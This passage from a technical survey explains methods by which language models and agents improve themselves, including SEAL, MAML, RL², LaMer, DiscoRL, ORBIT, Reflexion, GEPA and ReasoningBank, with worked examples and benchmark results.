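The other experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues had already shown that a model does better if it first trains briefly on the puzzle's examples, along with rotated, flipped and resized versions of them. This is called test-time training because it happens when the model receives the problem.

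In this experiment the model's self-edit is a short form. Four switches select the kinds of altered examples to include, and the other settings are the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on all the text or only on the output grids. Existing functions, not the model, then produce the training examples. Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, and ran one outer round on 11 puzzles with 15 self-edits each. For the test, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles.

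After outer-loop training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The model solved none of the puzzles when it had only the examples in its prompt. With the best settings designed by people, it solved all of them, but this was guaranteed because Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings.

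The result is therefore weak evidence about ARC as a whole. It also doesn't show that the model learned to fit the settings to each puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues had used the same settings for every puzzle, so a model that learned one good set of settings and repeated it would score well here. Zweiger and colleagues justify their small training set by saying that it only has to teach "a fixed self-edit".

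### What improves and what stays fixed

SEAL improves both the model's knowledge of a particular passage, stored in an adapter, and its skill at writing self-edits, stored in the updated θ. The skill carries over to new passages, since none of the 200 test passages appeared in training. Both changes are parameter-level, but the skill is also a learned ability to adapt, so it counts as a task-level change too.

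The skill makes SEAL recursive to a limited extent, because a model that writes better self-edits learns more from the next passage. The rest of the improver is fixed. Zweiger and colleagues chose the prompt, the way the adapter trains on text, and the rule that selects self-edits for the outer loop. People also wrote the questions and answers that supply the reward, so SEAL can't train on documents without them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Jyothish Pari, a lead author of the paper, told VentureBeat that they had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or model architectures.

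In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues gave the model control over more of the improver. Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote both its self-edits and the instructions for them, and it chose settings such as the learning rate. In one version, it could also see an archive of the two best and two worst sets of instructions so far. For comparison, they ran SEAL's original "implications" and "rewrite" prompts on the same model.

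Without the archive, accuracy on 200 test passages stayed between 26% and 29% over four rounds of training, about the same as with the "implications" prompt. With the archive, it started at 4.4% because the model had picked a learning rate high enough to damage its copies, then rose to 45.1% after two rounds and fell to 36.5% after four. The "rewrite" prompt gave the highest accuracy throughout, but accuracy fell with training from 50.3% to 40.7%, though in SEAL training had improved results with the same prompt.

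Three changes that Cheong and colleagues made could explain the decline. They left the original passage out of the training data, kept two self-edits per passage instead of one, and used settings tuned for an older model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Including the original passage may have kept the training accurate, since a paraphrase can slightly change a fact and nothing else in the data would correct it. *Agentic-TTT* (2026), which trains a policy to control test-time training, includes the passage in its SEAL setup. The rewrites also got shorter from round to round. Cheong and colleagues suspect that selection favored short rewrites with fewer errors, which gradually taught the model to leave facts out.

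The model's instructions also became less varied. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the five sets it wrote in each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with the archive, and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without it. Training on the winning instructions makes the model more likely to write similar ones, which then make up most of the next winners. The archive made this worse because the model never beat the two human-written prompts at the top of it, so it kept producing mixtures of them. Pedersen and colleagues' hypernetworks could recover from a change of task because the population kept some variety, but SEAL's outer loop has no equivalent way to maintain variety.

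### Forgetting over successive edits

In the main experiments, each passage either had its own adapter or shared one training run with all the others. An agent that learns as it works would have to add each change to the previous ones. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving the model eight passages in sequence. For each one, the model wrote a self-edit, trained on it and kept the change. After every update, they retested the model on the passages it had already trained on.

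Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, as the heat map reproduced by The Decoder also shows. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Many facts depend on the same weights, so changing them for one passage disturbs the answers about another. The model never collapsed completely, but eight edits is a very short series for an agent that is supposed to learn continually. The standard errors of 2 to 4 points also make small differences between results unreliable.

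SEAL's reward does not prevent this because it tests the copy only on the current passage. A self-edit that teaches the passage well but damages ten older facts still receives the full reward. Training on 200 passages together reached 43.8%, not far below the 47.0% for separate adapters, although the two setups used different amounts of generated text. This suggests that an adapter can store many passages and that the harm comes largely from training on them one after another, with no examples of the old material in the new data.

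Zweiger and colleagues propose penalizing self-edits that lower performance on earlier tasks. In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) use the same Qwen model and check each candidate edit against a limit on how much forgetting it may cause. They measured forgetting in three ways: the drop in exactly correct answers, the model's loss of confidence in its predictions, and the overall shift in its output probabilities (the KL divergence). Limits based on all three reduced forgetting, and the limit on lost answers gave the best cumulative results over short series of edits. Edits that shifted the output probabilities by similar amounts could have different effects on accuracy, so measuring the overall shift is a poor substitute for testing what the model still knows. But such a test requires a stored set of old questions and takes extra time for every edit.

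Pari suggested another direction to VentureBeat, based on evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. SEAL uses reinforcement learning only in its outer loop. The inner loop, which adds new facts to the weights, uses supervised training, so a new version would have to change that loop too in order to benefit. Pari mentioned the possibility of a SEAL that learns reward functions as well as training data.

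### The cost of scoring a self-edit

Scoring one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to train a copy of a language model and then test it. Other rewards are faster to compute. A math answer can be checked with a simple text comparison, and a reward model trained on human preferences usually runs only once. In the SQuAD experiment, one outer round required 750 inner loops (50 passages × 5 self-edits × 3 repetitions to average out the randomness of training), which took about six hours on two H100s, a type of high-end AI chip.

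Most of this computation is needed only once. After the model has learned to write good self-edits, it can write one for a new passage and train on it without scoring any alternatives. It still has to update its weights for each new passage, and Pari told VentureBeat that doing this while a model is in use will require new systems infrastructure. He also said that larger models were better at writing useful self-edits. But larger models also take more compute to train this way, because each inner loop requires more.

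The method in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, has no outer loop. When the agent is unsure about an input, it trains briefly on one example that it generates itself, then resets its weights. The agent chooses among possible actions, such as calls to different software tools, and the program treats an input as uncertain if the normalized scores of the top two actions are close.

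The method raised accuracy by an average of 5.48 points across four tests of tool use. On one of them, SealTool (which has no connection with SEAL), it beat standard fine-tuning with 1/68 as many training examples. A variant in which a stronger model wrote the examples did even better on complicated cases such as long conversations. The method needs no answer key, since it never checks whether the example it trained on was good. Acikgoz and colleagues think it works by bringing out knowledge that the model already has but doesn't reliably use. That would limit it to what the model already knows, whereas SEAL can take in facts from a new passage.

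Resetting the weights also prevents one update from damaging the next. But it erases what the agent learned, so if the same uncertain input returns later, the agent has to write an example and train on it again.

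## Meta-learning: training a system to adapt to new tasks

Test-Time Self-Improvement resets the agent's weights after every input, so the agent always starts from the same point. Meta-learning improves that starting point by training across many tasks, with each whole task counting as one training example.

The training has two loops, as in SEAL. An inner loop adapts the system to a single task, using a little experience from that task. An outer loop checks how well the adapted system does, then changes the system so that later adaptations go better. If the invoice agent practiced on hundreds of forms with different date formats, ordinary training might teach it only the most common format, while meta-learning could teach it to try one format, read the error message and switch.

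The outer loop can also improve the system's learning rule. Ren and colleagues begin their history of this idea with Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. In a complementary approach from 1991, Bengio and colleagues added parameters to the rule that adjusts a network's connections, so that training could improve the rule too.

### MAML: a starting point for learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the learning rule alone and trained only the starting weights. Their method, MAML, uses gradient descent to adapt to each task. Let L_i be the loss on task i, which measures the model's error, and let the inner loop take one step of size α:

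$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

Ordinary joint training looks for the weights θ with the lowest total loss over all the tasks. MAML looks for the weights with the lowest total loss after the inner step:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

One MAML update goes as follows:

1. The program picks a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, it takes one gradient step from θ on a few examples, which gives the adapted weights θ_i′.
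3. It measures the loss of each θ_i′ on new examples from the same task.
4. It calculates how the total of these losses depends on the original θ, and moves θ a small step of size β in the direction that lowers the total.
5. It discards the adapted weights and picks new tasks.

Step 4 is unusual because θ_i′ is itself the result of a gradient step. To compute the new gradient, the program has to differentiate through that earlier step, which involves the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes).

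A model with a single weight, θ, shows the effect. Task 1 has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task 2 has the loss (3/2)(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Joint training ends at θ = 0.75, close to task 2's solution, because task 2's loss rises three times as steeply. MAML with an inner step size of 0.25 ends at θ = 0.25, close to task 1's solution.

| Training method | Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step on each task |
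|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.164 |
| MAML | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.070 |

MAML's starting point has more than twice the loss before adapting but less than half the loss afterwards, because the model learns the two tasks at different speeds. The slope of task 1's loss is θ, so one step covers a quarter of the distance to its solution. The slope of task 2's loss is 3(θ − 1), so the same step size covers three quarters of the distance. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so one step leaves 56% of task 1's loss but only 6% of task 2's. It is therefore better to start near the slow task's solution, since one step nearly finishes the fast task from almost anywhere.

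The outer loop can find this point even if it starts from the joint solution, θ = 0.75. The inner steps move θ to 0.5625 on task 1 and 0.9375 on task 2, where the slopes of the losses are 0.5625 and −0.1875. The program converts these to slopes with respect to the original θ by multiplying each by one minus the product of the inner step size and the task's curvature. This factor is 0.75 for task 1 and 0.25 for task 2, which gives slopes of 0.422 and −0.047, or 0.375 in total. With an outer step size of 0.4, θ moves from 0.75 to 0.6, and further updates take it toward 0.25.

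Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version, which left out the curvature factors and made the computation about a third faster. In the example above, it would end at θ = 0.5, with a total loss of 0.094 after adapting, so it would get only part of the benefit. In their experiments, though, it did almost as well as full MAML. On MiniImagenet, a test in which a network sorts images into five new classes after seeing one example of each, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy and the first-order version 48.1%. A network with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning reached 28.9%. Finn and colleagues suspect that the curvature is close to zero in most cases for the kind of network they used.

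They also trained a network on sine waves of different heights and phases. Given a few points from a new wave, the network could fit the whole curve, even if all the points came from one half of it. A network with ordinary pretraining could not, because different waves in its training had given different outputs for the same input, and an average of many sine waves fits any one of them poorly. In a third set of experiments, simulated robots had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. MAML's policies did well after two or three gradient steps, each of which used 20 or 40 attempts. Conventional pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

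### RL²: adaptation in running memory

The inner loop doesn't have to change the weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives its latest observation, its previous action, the reward, and a signal for whether the episode (one attempt at a task) has ended. A trial is a series of episodes on the same task. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial, and the program clears it before the next trial.

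The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total reward over a whole trial. This objective encourages exploration, because a poor first episode can still lead to a higher total if it reveals something useful for later episodes. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only through its hidden state.

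Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, and the Gittins index, a strategy proved optimal for a closely related version of the problem, won 6.6 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7 times. But when they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the Gittins index. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had not produced it.

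On small, randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions, RL² also scored higher than the best standard algorithm over ten episodes (156.2 against 150.2) but lower over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Longer trials seem to make learning harder for the outer loop, which is a problem for agents that should keep adapting for weeks.

### A poor fit with the three kinds of change

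Meta-learning counts as task-level change here because of its purpose, but systems differ in where they store the results. RL² keeps the ability to adapt in its weights, while the adaptation itself happens in the hidden state and disappears at the end of the trial. With MAML, the adaptation is also a change to the weights. An engineer who saves the adapted weights θ_i′ has an ordinary parameter-level improvement on one task, and one who throws them away has only the improved starting point. (vSFT's hypernetwork, which gets its training offline, is another borderline case.)

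*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) makes this classification harder. It replaces the recurrent network's list of numbers with a small neural network that serves as the memory. At test time, gradient descent changes this network's weights during each episode. The program discards these weights when the episode ends and keeps only a short summary for later episodes of the same trial. If any change to the weights counts as parameter-level, METTA and RL² belong in different classes, even though their mechanisms do the same job. Sorting by how long a change lasts puts the two systems in the same class, but then MAML's adapted weights could go in either class, depending on whether someone saves them.

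The distinction affects performance on some tasks. When Najar and colleagues turned off the weight updates at test time, METTA did much worse in a maze where the only reward was at the goal. Turning off the updates made little difference on robot-arm tasks where the agent could see the goal's position. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the version without updates was still behind after 25 episodes. The updates seem to help mainly when the agent has to work out the task from its own experience.

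### Language agents that learn from failed attempts

A language model already has a running memory in its context, the text it receives before each response. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use this memory across several attempts in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task, each from the same initial state. They used Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The program adds the reflection and the record of the failed attempt to the context. LaMer updates the weights only during training, so at test time the model adapts through changes to its context.

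Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt by itself. LaMer also gives earlier attempts partial credit for rewards in later ones. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, training values the trial at

$$G = g_1 + 0.6\,g_2 + 0.36\,g_3$$

Suppose that solving the task earns a reward of 1, leaving out a further discount within each attempt. Solving it on the first attempt is still best, but a failed first attempt that leads to success on the second is worth 0.6 instead of nothing. Training also rewards each reflection according to the result of the attempt that follows it.

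Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). To keep the comparison fair, they gave LaMer and ordinary reinforcement learning 24 attempts each per task in training. LaMer's attempts were grouped into eight trials of three, while those for ordinary reinforcement learning were separate. The table compares LaMer with the best of the four ordinary methods they tried.

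| Environment | Ordinary RL, solved on first attempt | LaMer, solved on first attempt | Ordinary RL, solved within three | LaMer, solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than ordinary training before adapting and better after, the same trade-off as MAML in the worked example. Ordinary training would be the better choice on these benchmarks for an agent that gets only one attempt at each task. Extra attempts did little for agents trained the ordinary way, because training had made their behavior less varied and they tended to repeat themselves.

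LaMer's gains don't come from reflection alone. When the untrained model wrote reflections on its failures, it solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, about the same as without them (12.9%). After LaMer's training, the reflections were more useful than the full record of past attempts. With only reflections in its memory, the agent solved 80.5% of the Minesweeper boards, compared with 69.5% with only the record and 74.4% with both. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the reflections give shorter, more focused guidance.

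LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each attempt in a trial depends on the previous one, so they can't all run at once. The best amount of credit for later attempts also varied between environments, so it has to be tuned for each one. In Minesweeper, a factor of about 0.9 worked better than 0.6, presumably because uncovering the board takes more exploration. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to settings with several agents, and its agents also did well against opponents they had not met in training.

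### Learning the learning rule

MAML improves the starting weights and LaMer improves the use of context, but people wrote the rule that each uses to turn rewards or errors into weight changes. The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies their article in Nature, describes a system that learns this rule from experience.

Most reinforcement learning agents predict quantities such as the total reward they can expect after an action. Researchers choose these quantities and write the equations that use the predictions and rewards to update the agent. In DiscoRL, the agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning, and a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the equations. The meta-network defines the loss for both the agent's predictions and its choice of actions.

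The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule. Hundreds of agents then use it to learn in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures how well they do and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents learn better. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced the idea of learning both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

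Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They produced a second rule, Disco103, by adding these to the training environments. Finally, they tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that were not used to train either rule. On a number of benchmarks, the learned rules beat the best existing methods or came close. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover the rules. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unassigned predictions anticipated large rewards or how varied the agent's future actions would be.

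This changes the improver, the I in the update rule given earlier, and the change carries over to entirely new agents. But it adds only one level, because the procedure that improves the meta-network stays fixed. The choice of procedure also affects how well the learned rules generalize, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several options. Some of them produce rules as mathematical formulas, which people can read more easily than a meta-network's weights.

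### When the new task is unlike the training tasks

A meta-learned system has adapted to its training tasks as a group, and it can do worse than an ordinary one when a new task doesn't belong to that group. Suppose we add a third task to the worked example, with the loss ½(θ − 1)². The model learns it as slowly as task 1, but its solution is the same as task 2's. After one step, the loss is 0.158 from MAML's starting point of 0.25 and 0.018 from the joint solution of 0.75. MAML's starting point is good only if slow tasks have solutions near zero, as the one slow task in training did. Similarly, an invoice agent that has practiced on forms with helpful error messages may have learned nothing useful for a form that rejects dates without explanation.

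Robotics has the longest record of systems transferring poorly to unfamiliar tasks. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to using meta-reinforcement learning. The usual test is Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a door or assembling parts. In the ML10 version, a system trains on ten of the tasks and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five (*Meta-World+*, 2025).

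In the original *Meta-World* (2019) experiments with ML10, RL² succeeded 86.9% of the time on the training tasks. On the new tasks, it succeeded 35.8% of the time and MAML 31.6%. These figures average each task's best success rate, so they may be too high. Progress after that was slow. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods on the same five new tasks, and MAML, by then eight years old, had the best average rank (2.25, compared with 3.10 for RL²). Five tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and the methods were nearly tied on one of them, but the more recent methods had no clear advantage.

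METTA does considerably better. Its success rate on the new tasks is over 50% in both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 points higher than that of earlier methods. It still fails on a large share of attempts, even though the new tasks use the same robot arm and the agent can see where the goal is.

Language agents start with broad knowledge from pretraining, which could make unfamiliar tasks easier. Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested it on two others. It succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% of the time at finding and placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. On the four training chores, it succeeded between 89.5% and 100% of the time. The test chores were not very different from the training chores, which included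 heating an object and putting it away.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a harder test. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts per task and a reward for each success. Their method, ORBIT, keeps the full record of earlier attempts in the context and doesn't prompt the model to reflect. They then tested the model on 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, in which the player has to work out a hidden sequence. The success rates on the third attempt were:

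| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is the strongest evidence here that a system can learn to adapt in a way that carries over to new tasks. Mastermind resembles Wordle in giving structured feedback on guesses at something hidden, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, including Wordle, made the model worse at Mastermind. The maze result is less clear-cut because ordinary training accounts for most of the gain and most of the extra exploration. After failing a maze once, the untrained model visited 1.6 new positions on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the agent with ordinary training and 4.7 for the ORBIT agent.

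Qwen3-14B, a larger model trained with ORBIT, matched OpenAI's much stronger general model GPT-5.2 on these two games. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because a record of more attempts would not fit in the model's context, so it is unknown whether the improvement continues over dozens of attempts.

Like Oh and colleagues, they think progress will come from a larger and more varied set of training environments, and DiscoRL's results improved as the set grew. People usually have to choose and build those environments, although systems such as POET generate them automatically.

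## Reflexion and GEPA: improving the instructions of a frozen model

LaMer trains a model to use written reflections on its failures. Having an agent write such reflections is an older idea, and at first it involved no training. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a frozen model writes a short diagnosis of each failure and reads it before the next attempt. Later methods, including GEPA, keep the lessons and apply them to new tasks.

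### Reflexion: a diagnosis before the next attempt

A Reflexion agent has three parts. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator judges the attempt, and a language model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a diagnosis. The program adds the diagnosis to the actor's context and restarts the task. It usually keeps only the latest one to three diagnoses, so that they fit in the context.

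In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without diagnoses had a success rate about 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

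For programming tasks, the evaluator runs tests that the model has written itself, so its results are only as reliable as those tests. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. On MBPP, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, and the agent submits such programs without diagnosing their errors. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% by itself, 60% with tests but no diagnoses, 52% with diagnoses but no tests, and 68% with both. The drop to 52% and the rise to 68% are each a difference of only four problems. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke it.

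The method also needs a capable model. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving. It needed to try very different searches, but its diagnoses didn't suggest any.

The note about desk 1 is useless in any other room, so Reflexion corrects an agent within a task but doesn't make it better at other tasks. For a lasting improvement, the agent needs a lesson that applies to other tasks, such as remembering where the lamp is while looking for the mug, and a place to store that lesson. GEPA puts its lessons in the prompt that precedes every task. Other systems store them in a memory and retrieve the ones that seem relevant.

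### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto") for systems with one or more modules, each with its own prompt. For example, one module might write search queries while another summarizes the results. In GEPA, a candidate is a complete set of prompts for these modules.

GEPA needs a set of practice tasks and a set of validation tasks. The program first scores a simple starting candidate on every validation task, then repeats these steps:

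1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one module to change.
2. It runs the candidate on three practice tasks and records the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. A language model reads the module's current prompt and these records, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. The program runs the new candidate on the same three tasks and drops it unless its average score is higher.
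5. If the score is higher, the program scores the new candidate on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation tasks.

In step 3, the model has to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", so the prompts become quite detailed. One module had to write a second search query after the first search had found part of an answer. Its starting prompt was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version instructed the module to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the module should search for the region.

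The obvious rule for step 1 is to pick the candidate with the best average, but this can throw away useful lessons. Suppose the invoice agent has two candidate prompts. Prompt A explains date formats, and prompt B explains how to convert currencies. They get these scores on three validation tasks:

| Prompt | Strict date format | Foreign currency | Several due dates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
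| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Prompt A is better on average, but only B does well on foreign currency. GEPA keeps building on any candidate that has the best score on at least one task, unless another candidate is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. It picks among these candidates at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best, so it would pick A two thirds of the time and B one third. If a rewrite of B added rules about dates and scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the rewrite would replace both A and B.

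This rule maintains variety, which SEAL's outer loop could not do. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with always picking the candidate with the best average score, using Qwen3-8B on four sets of tasks. The average across the four sets rose from 48.8 to 61.3 with GEPA's rule but only to 54.9 with the simpler one. GEPA is not recursive, however, because the instructions for rewriting prompts and the rule for selecting candidates stay the same.

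### The comparison with GRPO

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 24,000 rollouts for each of six sets of tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding the articles relevant to a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows constraints on its output. In PUPA, the system must get help from an untrusted model without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems.

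| Tasks | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead of 6 points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four sets its lead averages 0.7 points, and on AIME-2025 it did worse than GRPO. The feedback on HotpotQA and HoVer lists the documents the system still has to find. GEPA's model can read this list, but GRPO learns only from the score. The results therefore support the main argument of Agrawal and colleagues, that a model can learn more per attempt from words than from a number, but mostly for tasks where the feedback is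 this informative.

Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, and that prompt improved the score by only 1.7 points. Based on the full budgets in the table, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. It used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation tasks. HotpotQA had 300 such tasks, so its budget was enough for at most 22 candidates.

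The GRPO baseline was reasonable but small. Agrawal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 for 500 steps of 48 attempts each, tried several values for the main settings by hand, and used validation scores to decide when to stop. They also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap. But they say that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 suggests that the training hadn't got very far. The settings were also cautious compared with those in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which runs both GEPA and reinforcement learning on a larger Qwen3 model. For two of its three tasks, it uses a learning rate 20 times higher and batches of 1,024 attempts. The best settings depend on the model and the task, so this is only a hint. The comparison with GRPO shows that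 GEPA learns more from a few thousand attempts, but not that it would still be ahead after a long training run.

GEPA doesn't need access to a model's weights, so it also works on models that GRPO can't train because their developers keep the weights private. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the same six sets from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B gave GPT-4.1 mini most of the same gain, raising its average to 62.0.

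Later results are more mixed. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they were optimized for, but handwritten prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores suggest tests of only 36 questions. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave GEPA 250 evaluations per run, and 15 of 21 runs returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 evaluations, only 5% of runs did. GEPA can also fail with many more evaluations. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions only where a human adviser had done so, and in about 8,000 evaluations GEPA found no prompt better than the original.

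Prompt optimization and weight training can also work together. The method in *P^2O* (2026) runs GEPA on hard examples as part of reinforcement learning. This could help when every attempt in a group fails, because a prompt that produces even a few successes gives the training successful attempts to reinforce.

### Memories that grow from task to task

GEPA stops when its budget runs out, and the prompt stays fixed after that. But an agent in daily use keeps getting new tasks, usually without an answer key. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives such an agent a memory of short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. Before each task, the program retrieves the lessons most similar to the task and adds them to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts new lessons, either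 strategies that worked or mistakes to avoid. The program adds these to the memory.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%, and the agent needed fewer steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose less, from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where the agent repairs real software, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%. When the agent compared five attempts at the same task before writing the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash's WebArena score rose further, to 51.8%.

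Lessons from failures, which can state what to avoid, improved the agent's results. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. An older method, Agent Workflow Memory, stores routines from successful attempts. Its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues added failed attempts, whose routines are bad examples to copy.

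The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. This is a good sign for using agents that have to grade themselves. It also suggests that much of a lesson's value doesn't depend on knowing whether the attempt succeeded.

ReasoningBank only ever adds lessons. *Hippo* (2026) warns that accumulating experience without consolidating it can eventually make an agent worse than one with no memory. Having the model rewrite its notes from time to time, the natural remedy, can also leave it worse off than having no memory, as *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper describes an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, that rewrote its entire memory at every step. After 60 steps, the memory was 18,282 tokens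 (word fragments) long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse".

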